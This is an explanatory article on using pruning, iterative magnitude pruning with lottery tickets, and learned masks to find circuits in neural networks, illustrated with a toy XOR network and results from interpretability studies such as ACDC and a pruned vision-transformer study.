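# Pruning, lottery tickets and learned masks as ways to find circuits in neural networks

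## What a subnetwork would have to show to explain a model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody decides beforehand what any one weight is for. Training usually produces a dense model, in which almost every weight is nonzero. Pruning removes weights or whole units. Engineers prune models to save memory and computing time, and many models can still do their task with most of their weights removed.

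That tolerance also interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. If a small subnetwork can do the same task as the full network, it might show how the full network does it. It might also be an artefact that the pruning procedure assembled from the model's parts. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with a very small network.

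### A network with three hidden units

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Three hidden units stand between the inputs and the output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2)

The output is y = 1 + 3h₁ − 6h₂ − h₃, and the answer is yes when y is above zero. The units are nodes, and the nine connections between them are edges, each with one weight.

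A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks what to keep. The mask (1, 1, 0) over the hidden units keeps h₁ and h₂ and drops h₃, along with its three edges. The remaining units and edges form a subnetwork. A mask over edges would have nine entries and could cut a single connection, such as the one from x₁ to h₃.

To run the subnetwork, one must still choose what the output unit receives in place of h₃. Replacing a node's or an edge's signal is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the node's average, which for h₃ is 2 over the four possible inputs.

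| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y, full network | y, h₃ at zero | y, h₃ at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The mask is the same in both columns, but h₃ looks indispensable only under zero ablation, where the subnetwork outputs yes for every case and gets two of the four wrong. Under mean ablation it gets all four right. The results differ because h₃ supplies both a constant offset and a slight preference for x₂ over x₁. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the preference.

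A third option, resampling, replaces the node's value with the one it had on some other input. Here that value would be 1, 2 or 3, and the four answers stay right with any of them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, citing the argument that zeros and means push a model too far from any state it would normally be in, but their results don't settle which method is better. On a small language model that completes Python documentation, their search with resampling returned 98 edges and matched the model fairly well, while the same search with zeros returned 177 edges and matched it much worse. On two tiny models compiled from known programs, however, zeros recovered the known wiring perfectly and resampling did poorly.

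Finding a circuit in a real model also requires deciding what counts as a node. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses single neurons and channels as nodes and counts every nonzero weight between two of them as an edge. Conmy and colleagues mostly use larger nodes such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model. A circuit with a few dozen edges between nodes this large may still contain a great many weights.

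### Circuits, and what it means for one to be faithful

A circuit is a subnetwork proposed as the part of a model that carries out a particular behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers had traced the components responsible by hand before Conmy and colleagues automated the tracing with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal at each edge with the signal from a prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour. If this widens the gap between the circuit's output and the model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. One run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and the earlier manual work had found all 68.

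Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit matches what the full model does. Researchers nearly always measure it on outputs. A typical measure is the main score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which runs the model and the ablated circuit on the same prompts and averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Other scores use only the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. The choice of score matters even in the toy network, where the subnetwork with h₃ at its mean always gives the full network's answer, but its numerical output is off by 1 on half the inputs.

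A subnetwork can do the task well without being faithful to the model. One 258-edge circuit for the Python task had a larger average margin for the right answer than the whole model did (0.58 against 0.48). This can happen because some components of a language model work against the right answer, and Conmy and colleagues warn that searches guided by a single score tend to leave such components out.

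A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when the circuit itself is ablated. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ are sufficient under mean ablation, as the last column of the table shows. They are also necessary, because holding both at their means and leaving h₃ alone gives only one correct answer out of four. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their circuits.

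Testing whether a circuit is necessary does little to distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one, because large networks break easily when a chunk is removed. *Query Circuits* (2025) scored the complements of its circuits, meaning everything the circuits left out, and found their faithfulness close to that of random circuits. This was true whichever search had produced the circuit, even when the circuit was poor.

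A sufficient circuit can still be incomplete if the model has a backup mechanism. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two attention heads could trigger the output. ACDC kept only one of them, so the circuit it found was sufficient but described half the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore lists completeness, whether a circuit captures every component the model uses for the task, as a separate requirement.

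### Why dense weights are hard to read

We can read the toy network because each of its units does one job. In dense models, most units, including neurons and attention heads, respond to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several.

Two units can hold three features. For example, feature A could set the units to (1, 0), feature B to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C to (−0.5, −0.87), three directions spaced evenly around a circle. A later unit can detect A by reading the first number and treating negative values as zero. It gets 1 when only A is present and 0 when only B or C is. If A and B occur together it gets 0.5, an error that is tolerable if the features seldom coincide. But the weights become harder to interpret, because the first unit and every weight attached to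 it serve all three features. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the general point that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

This is a problem for pruning because a mask can only keep or remove a whole weight. It cannot keep the part that serves A while removing the part that serves B. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, leaves open whether it is fundamentally right or only useful in practice.

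### An old hope

The idea that smaller networks are easier to understand goes back at least to the end of the 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that the inside of a network looks like "a big pile of goo" and proposed trimming it. They estimated how much the error would rise without each unit, removed the least relevant one, retrained the network and repeated the process. They thought that someone trying to understand a network might well prefer a simple version that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

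A few years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the choice of what to remove on a firmer mathematical footing. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, starts from a network that training has brought to a minimum of its error E. There the first derivatives vanish, and a small change δw in the weights raises the error by about ½ δwᵀHδw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to every pair of weights. The method then asks which change to all the weights together would bring one weight, w_q, to zero at the least cost. The answer has a closed form:

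L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The method deletes the weight with the smallest L_q, adjusts the others by the amounts the same calculation gives, and repeats until the next deletion would increase the error too much. A small weight is not always dispensable, because the denominator of L_q can also be small. On an XOR network with nine weights, deleting the smallest weight removed one that the network needed, and no amount of retraining repaired the damage.

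On the MONK's problems, a set of three benchmark tasks, the method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork concluded that the logical rules behind the data could be recovered from the pruned network, and that pruning might help answer the criticism that neural networks are unintelligible.

The rules were the ones that had generated the data, and the experimenters knew them in advance. The pruned network is poor evidence of whether the original 58-weight network had followed them, because the method changed the surviving weights at every step.

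Three decades later, Conmy and colleagues judged that progress towards interpretability through pruning was "limited". They gave this judgment in one sentence of a survey of related work, with a single example, but their own results were more favourable to pruning. Two of the three search methods they compared were adapted pruning techniques, and one of those recovered most of several known circuits.

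### When the zeros come in, and what happens to the weights

Methods that all go by the name of pruning or sparsity differ in two respects that decide what their output can be evidence for.

| Procedure | When it imposes sparsity | What happens to the surviving weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning a finished model | After training | They stay, or change in a correction or in further training |
| Pruning and retraining | After a first round of training | They return to early values and train again |
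| Masking frozen weights | After training, by a search over masks | They keep their values exactly |
| Training under a sparsity constraint | During training | They develop in the presence of the zeros |

Masking frozen weights supports the most direct claim about the original model, since every weight in the subnetwork keeps its original value. Retraining weakens that claim because the surviving weights can learn to do what the deleted ones did, and the result is then a second model derived from the first. A model trained from the start with mostly zero weights has no dense original to explain, so the question is whether the sparse model is itself easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues list pruning and penalties on the number of nonzero weights as ways of building more readable models. That is a reasonable use of these methods, but using them to explain an existing model is harder.

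### Four checks

Four questions can be put to the output of any of these procedures.

1. The output check: does the subnetwork give the model's outputs on the task?
2. The fresh-input check: does it also do so on inputs that played no part in finding it?
3. The role check: do its nodes do the same thing in the subnetwork as in the full model?
4. The control check: does the same search fail where there is nothing to find?

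Most published evidence concerns the output check, and even that result can depend on the measure used. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with better KL faithfulness agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. They acknowledge that some disagreement is expected, because a tiny shift near a decision boundary can change an answer while a large shift elsewhere leaves it the same. But both measures concern only output, and if they can rank circuits differently, a high score on one is weak evidence for a claim about the inside of the model.

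In the toy network, a subnetwork can pass the output check and still fail on new inputs. Suppose the search uses only the first three rows of the table. Over those rows h₂ is always 0 and h₃ averages 2, so a mask that keeps only h₁ and sets the others to their means gives y = 3h₁ − 1, which is right on all three rows. On the missing input (1, 1), the same formula gives 5, a clear yes, when the correct answer is no. The subnetwork computes "at least one" instead of the model's "exactly one", and the first three rows can't reveal the difference because both functions give the same answers there.

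Researchers look for failures of this kind in several ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit on one variant of a task and scores it on test data from the others. The drop from its score on the original variant measures how much the circuit depends on its data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the model everywhere in a small input region. Circuits tested only on sampled inputs were about the same size but much less robust in these regions. Average scores can also hide failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which circuits with acceptable overall scores performed very differently from input to input and did badly on adversarially chosen inputs.

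A subnetwork can give the right answer on every input and still misrepresent how the full model works. In an example from Mozer and Smolensky, a network learned to tell eastbound from westbound trains by seven features of their cars. Either of two pairs of features was enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. The trained network relied on nearly all seven features, because six of them were partly correlated with the answer. Trimming with retraining reduced the inputs to one of the two sufficient pairs in all 100 runs, compared with an expected 9.5% of runs for random removal. This found a minimal rule for classifying the trains, but it didn't explain the original network, which had followed neither rule.

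A node's role therefore has to be checked in the intact model. This is trivial in the toy network, because h₁ and h₂ read the inputs directly and compute the same values whatever happens to h₃. In a deeper network, a retained node may receive ablated signals from earlier layers and behave differently than it would in an ordinary run. Researchers who used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small picks a pronoun ("So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" calls for "he") made this check. The circuit led them to expect that certain attention heads attend to the name, and those heads did so when nothing was ablated. Such evidence takes longer to gather than a faithfulness score and is much rarer.

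As a control, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model by permuting weights within its attention layers and the bias terms elsewhere. This destroys the behaviour but leaves many statistics of the activations roughly unchanged. They then ran each search on the scrambled model, looking for a circuit that reproduced the original model's outputs. All the methods did better on the real model. With zero ablation, however, the two methods adapted from pruning also partly succeeded on the scrambled one. One of these ranks attention heads by importance, and the other, Subnetwork Probing, learns a mask by gradient descent. Subnetwork Probing succeeded to some extent even with resampling. A search that can extract the behaviour from a network that lacks it may be supplying part of that behaviour, so its score on a trained model means little without its score on the scrambled version.

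## Magnitude pruning of a finished model

Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork's method, needs the second derivative of the error for every pair of weights. These derivatives fit in a small table for a network of 58 weights, but a vision model with 85 million weights would need a table with about 7 × 10¹⁵ entries. People who prune large models therefore usually use a much cruder method, which is to rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero. They then train the remaining weights a little longer to regain the lost accuracy, which is called recovery finetuning. The fraction of weights set to zero is the model's sparsity.

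### Ranking the weights

Let W_ij be the weight that connects input j to output unit i. Its magnitude score is its absolute value:

S_ij = |W_ij|

Computing this takes no data. But a weight's effect also depends on the signal it multiplies, and a small weight on a strong input can move the output more than a large weight on a weak one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore added the input to the score. Their method, Wanda (from "weights and activations"), runs some examples through the model, records what each layer receives, and computes

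S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the examples. Wanda ranks the weights of each output unit separately, so every unit loses the same fraction of its connections.

Suppose an output unit has three inputs and has to lose one of them.

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
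| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.2. Wanda removes the weight of 0.4, and would keep the 0.2 longest of all.

Deleting W_ij changes unit i's sum on each example by W_ij times input j. The Wanda score is the norm of these changes over all examples. The score also follows from the Hassibi–Stork formula if we take E to be half the squared change in one unit's sum and ignore correlations between inputs. The Hessian then has only the diagonal entries ‖X_j‖₂², and L_q becomes half the square of the Wanda score. This shortcut ignores that the errors from several deletions can add up or cancel, and it ignores what later layers do with the result.

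*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes plain magnitude pruning as effective for smaller networks but poor on large ones. Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to prune large language models without retraining.

Neither score measures how much a weight matters to a particular behaviour. Pruning keeps a weight because it is large, or because its input is large on the examples the experimenter supplied. The remaining subnetwork is a sparser version of the whole model, and researchers still have to search it for a circuit. They hope to find a simpler one than they would in the dense model.

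### What recovery finetuning adds

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned the image classifier GoogLeNet in several ways. Without further training, the pruned networks performed almost at chance. After 89% of the weights were removed in one step, about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining brought accuracy back up to 66%. Pruning to the same level in stages, with retraining after each stage, gave 68%.

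This much training can improve a network as well as repair the damage from pruning. The best pruned GoogLeNet, with 60% of its parameters removed, reached 72.3%, while the original network had scored below 70.5%. Von Rad and Seuffert suspected that the extra training had caused the improvement, so they also trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more epochs, and it reached 72.1%. They took the remaining 0.2 points as a sign that pruning had helped, but training alone accounts for most of the gain.

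The same confound can affect any comparison of interpretability. Comparing a pruned and finetuned model only with its dense original doesn't separate the effects of pruning from those of finetuning.

### Clusters in the surviving weights

If pruning simplified a network, its wiring might show it first. The neurons might fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, which a researcher could then study one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups. They drew each network as a graph in which the edge between two neurons is as heavy as the absolute value of the weight between them, and a standard algorithm divided the graph into 12 groups. They graded the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

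n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the edge weight attached to each neuron in the group. Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated, and dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share.

Sparse graphs are easier to divide than full ones, whatever the network has learned. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, which keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The results below are for handwritten digits (MNIST), with five training runs in each row. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A CNN, or convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Pruning set 90% of each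 network's weights to zero.

| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (average) | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, unpruned | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the MLPs by 1.14, but it lowered that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the drop comes from having more zeros. The remaining effect is real but small. In the pruned MLPs, an average of 74% of a group's edge weight leaves the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled ones. Pruning is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for clusters. After pruning, the small CNNs were harder to divide than their own shuffles, and a larger CNN was reliably easier to divide than its shuffles only when pruning was combined with dropout, a training method that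 randomly silences neurons. Six well-known unpruned image classifiers were all easier to divide than nearly all of their shuffles.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 320 shuffles and four groups, and its results depended heavily on the data. All ten MLPs trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than all of their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one was more modular than all of its shuffles and five were less modular than all of theirs. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

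Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters appear when the data has no pattern to learn, by training MLPs on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, too many to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clustered than every shuffle, by about as wide a margin as networks trained on real pictures. Clusters therefore come with learning and not with pruning alone. But random labels have no subtasks that a module could perform, so if memorising them also produces clusters, a cluster in the weights is poor evidence that a group of neurons does a job a person could describe.

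To study what the groups do, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured how far accuracy fell when they silenced the group, and how consistently its neurons responded to the same features. The groups were important to accuracy more often than chance would predict, though not always more important on average. Their neurons also responded more consistently to the same features than those in random groups, but not more consistently to the same classes. This is some evidence that the groups are more than a property of the graph. It doesn't show what a given group computes, and according to the 2020 paper, its methods gave "almost no understanding" of that.

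### Scores for units and heatmaps

Von Rad and Seuffert looked at single units instead of groups, using an automated measure called the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. The score treats images that activate a unit strongly or weakly as an explanation of that unit, and estimates from visual similarity how well they predict its response to new images. Across their pruned GoogLeNets, the pruning rate and the average score had no visible relation (the correlation was 0.092).

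This result is not reliable evidence in either direction, because networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance among 1,000 classes, could also score highly. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mostly sorted images by colour would have very predictable units but be useless as a classifier. The score measures how predictable a network's units are, and they can be predictable even when the network's decisions are not understandable.

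Results are more mixed for heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a decision. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned four image classifiers in rounds, removing the smallest 20% of the weights each time and retraining in between. They measured how much of each heatmap fell on the pictured object. Two CNNs had a "sweet spot" at low sparsity (15% in one, about 26% in the other) where accuracy and heatmaps both improved. A vision transformer called ViT-B-32 had no sweet spot, and one kind of heatmap got steadily worse as it was pruned. However, sparser models had also been through more rounds of training, which may partly explain the sweet spots.

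### A dense control with the same finetuning

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, controlled for this confound. The main model studied was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and passes them through 12 blocks of attention and MLP layers. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, with Wanda or by magnitude, and finetuned the result for two epochs. As a control, Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way. Any difference between the original model and the control is due to finetuning, and any difference between the control and a pruned model is due to pruning.

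| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | Wanda, 70% | Wanda, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neuron discriminability | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Heatmap's gain over random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap, which follows the method of Filan and colleagues, is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights. A larger gap means clearer groups than chance would give. Finetuning did not change the gap, while pruning doubled it at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled it at 90%. With 12 groups, the average share of edge weight leaving a group is about 2 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies before pruning, 4.5 points lower at 70% sparsity and 9 points lower at 90%. Zhang then shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions,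 which preserves the pattern of zeros. The gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 against these copies, so most of the added structure comes from which weights pruning removed.

The control matters most for neuron discriminability, which runs from 0.5 to 1 and rates how well single neurons in the last block separate one class of image from the others. In DeiT-III, finetuning lowered discriminability by 0.080 and pruning raised it by 0.018. Comparing only the dense model with the 70%-sparse one would wrongly attribute the net drop of 0.062 to pruning. In a second model, DeiT-B, both finetuning and pruning lowered discriminability. Across all the neuron, feature and heatmap measures on DeiT-III, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% sparsity in 10 of 14 comparisons. Finetuning also raised the model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, which explains part of its effect on one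 of the heatmap scores.

The heatmap results can mislead in a different way. One common test deletes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. If the heatmap is good, the most important pixels go first and confidence should fall quickly. Pruned models scored better on this test because they had become fragile. They also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, and the heatmap's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 to almost nothing at 90% sparsity.

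### Class circuits at matched fidelity

Those measures don't show whether a decision has become simpler, so Zhang extracted a class circuit for each of 100 image classes in each model. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that still reproduces the model's yes-or-no decision about one class when all other nodes are mean-ablated. Zhang used a learned mask to select each circuit from 74,160 candidate nodes, which are attention heads' queries, keys and values, MLP units, and single dimensions of several other signals.

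Comparing the sizes of such circuits fairly is harder than it sounds, since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be worse. Zhang scored each circuit's agreement with its own model by Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters when a model is badly damaged. Suppose a model recognises a class in only 10 of 100 test images. A circuit that never recognises the class agrees with the model 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ among the compared models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until they only just reached it. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the lowest κ among the pruned models' circuits was 0.68, so the dense model's circuit was trimmed from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

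At matched fidelity, circuits held an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the four Wanda models. All four differences are small but statistically distinguishable from zero, and they run against the expectation that pruning simplifies decisions. Only about a third of the classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. In a separate comparison, also at matched fidelity, that included the finetuned dense control, finetuning added 0.24 percentage points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more, by 2.12 points over the dense model. The circuits of different classes also did not become more separate. Nodes common to at least 90% of them made up 2.7% of the dense model and between 2.8% and 3.1% of the pruned ones.

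In absolute terms, the pruned circuits contain three to nine times fewer weights than the dense ones. The dense circuits hold 22.8% of the model's weights. At 70% sparsity, the circuits hold 24.2% of the surviving weights, but only 30% of the weights survive, so this is about 7.3% of the original number. At 90% sparsity, they hold 24.9% of the surviving 10%, or 2.5% of the original number. The circuits have fewer weights because the whole model has fewer, and their share of the surviving weights rises slightly. A reader who wants to trace every connection has fewer to trace, but there are just as many nodes to interpret, about 11,000 (15% of 74,160).

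The exact circuit sizes are only a rough guide. Changing the penalty that keeps circuits small fourfold reduced the dense circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, although the pruned ones stayed larger at every setting. Zhang also had to restrain a rescaling effect in the LayerNorm layers. Without this restraint, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller, but not reliably. The pruned circuits may also have been larger because the pruned models were more fragile. When a random 10% of nodes were fixed at their means, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models about half, and the 90%-sparse models almost none, so a pruned model may need more nodes just to survive the ablation. In a check on 20 classes that used resampling instead of mean ablation, the circuits of one 70%-sparse model were still larger than the dense ones, but there was no longer a clear difference at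 90%. It is therefore safer to conclude that pruning did not reduce the number of nodes in the circuits than that it increased it.

It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond the models tested. *Sparse but Not Simpler* is a preprint that tests two closely related models, both trained on the same labelled photographs. Its statistical intervals reflect variation between classes but not between repeated finetuning runs or searches. Zhang did not train the same architecture from scratch with sparse weights. That would be the natural comparison, because Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in language models trained that way. Zhang guesses that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Neither pruning score rewards keeping classes apart, which is consistent with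 that guess but does not establish it.

### Restoring a circuit's weights

A circuit of 11,000 nodes might also be an artefact of the search. Zhang tested the dense model's circuits by putting their weights back into a damaged model, whereas the usual test removes a circuit from an intact one.

Zhang first pruned the dense model to 70% in one step, without finetuning, so that the missing weights were the only cause of damage. The damage to a class is the drop in the model's average log-probability for the right answer on that class's images. Zhang then restored the original values of some of the pruned weights that had both ends inside the class's dense circuit. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks, and the rest of the model stayed pruned.

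Restoring these weights undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Accuracy on the American alligator, the class with the largest drop, had fallen from 92% to 48% and returned to 92%.

Restoring millions of weights might help regardless of where they came from, so Zhang also restored control sets of about the same size. These came from the circuits of other classes, from random sets of nodes, and from weights outside the circuit with similar pruning scores in the same layers. No control undid more than 42% of the damage. The control with similar pruning scores sometimes had too few weights, so Zhang repeated the comparison with equal numbers of circuit and control weights in every layer and score range. For Wanda, the class's own circuit then undid 94% of the damage and the control undid 8%.

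As a stronger baseline, Zhang tried five scores that pick important weights for a class without finding a circuit. The best of them undid 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% of the damage from magnitude pruning, compared with 95% and 82% for a fresh sample of the circuit's weights. Importance scores for single weights evidently miss something that the circuits capture about which parts of the model a class's decision depends on. In DeiT-B, the class's own circuit undid 80% of Wanda's damage, while other classes' circuits undid at most 37%.

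This is better evidence than a faithfulness score alone. The search found the circuits by ablating nodes in the dense model on training images, while the restoration test changes weights in a pruned model and measures the effect on new images. A circuit that scored well only because of how mean ablation works would have no obvious reason to pass. However, the test locates the weights that the model needs for a class without showing what they compute. Two runs of the search with the same settings can also return sets of nodes that only partly overlap.

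The test also supports the dense model's circuits specifically. It uses pruning as a controlled way to damage the model, and the circuits that predict how to repair the damage come from the model before pruning. Zhang did not run the test on circuits extracted from the pruned models, so it gives no reason to treat a pruned model as an explanation of the dense one.

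## Lottery tickets, where the subnetwork is retrained

Recovery finetuning adjusts the trained values of the surviving weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) instead kept only the mask, reset each surviving weight to its random value from before training, and trained the sparse network from there. Researchers had generally found that pruned architectures trained from scratch reach a lower accuracy than the original network. Frankle and Carbin's sparse networks matched the original's accuracy, provided that each weight started from its own initial value.

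### Iterative magnitude pruning

The procedure is called iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). With a refinement from later work, it runs as follows.

1. Give the network random weights θ₀.
2. Train it for k steps and save a copy of the weights, θ_k.
3. Continue training to the end.
4. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero, and record the survivors in a mask m.
5. Return the survivors to their saved values. The network is now m ⊙ θ_k, where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask.
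6. Train again with the zeros fixed, and repeat steps 4 to 6 until the network is sparse enough.

Step 5 is known as rewinding. Frankle and Carbin used k = 0, which resets the weights to their random initial values. The pruning rate varies between papers. If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

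The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn equally well alone, from those same starting weights. Suppose the dense network f(x; θ₀) reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at training step j, with test accuracy a. Suppose the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), with its mask fixed, does so at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m for which

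j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights the mask keeps and |θ| is the total number. A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket.

The first test was on an MLP with 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets stayed at least as accurate as the full network until only 3.6% of the weights remained. Frankle and Carbin also trained the same subnetworks from new random starting weights. Those networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy started to fall below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained. The mask alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The name "lottery ticket" comes from the idea that some connections happened to draw starting values that made them easy to train.

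### Why later work rewound to an early step

The original method failed on deeper networks trained at their usual learning rates. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets, and the masked networks did no better when reset to their original starting values than when given new ones. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps produced winning tickets in VGG-19, but even with this change, they found none in Resnet-18, a smaller network, at its usual rate.

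*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) therefore changed the claim and looks for a mask m and an early step k such that m ⊙ θ_k, not necessarily m ⊙ θ₀, trains to full accuracy in the remaining steps. According to *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019), rewinding to only a few steps into training had greatly improved tickets on large image datasets.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) offers an explanation for why rewinding helps. Training presents the data in a random order, so two copies of a network with identical weights drift apart. If they separate at the very beginning, the error can rise along the straight line between their final weights, but if they separate slightly later, it stays low. A mask comes from the final weights of one run, so it may not suit a network that is heading for a different solution. Rewinding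 to that later point, rather than to the very beginning, makes retraining more likely to reach a solution similar to the first run's.

*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) showed that large networks could be rewound all the way to their random weights when the training method was stable in this sense from the start. Its experiments also supported an earlier suggestion that tickets retrain to the same region of solutions as the dense network, though not always to the same basin within it. The paper concluded that IMP could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network. On that view, the ticket owes its success less to lucky initial weights than to the mask, which stores part of the result of the first training run.

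### A second network

Because a ticket is retrained, its accuracy shows only that a sparse network with this mask can learn the task from these early weights. It is not direct evidence of how the dense network performs the task.

The XOR network from the start of this account can illustrate the difference. A mask there kept two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which detect "at least one" and "both". Retraining the same two units, with the same edges, could also arrive at this solution:

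h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

This network also gives the correct output for all four inputs, but h₁ now detects x₁ without x₂, and h₂ detects x₂ without x₁. Attributing the retrained network's algorithm to the original would therefore be wrong about both units, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

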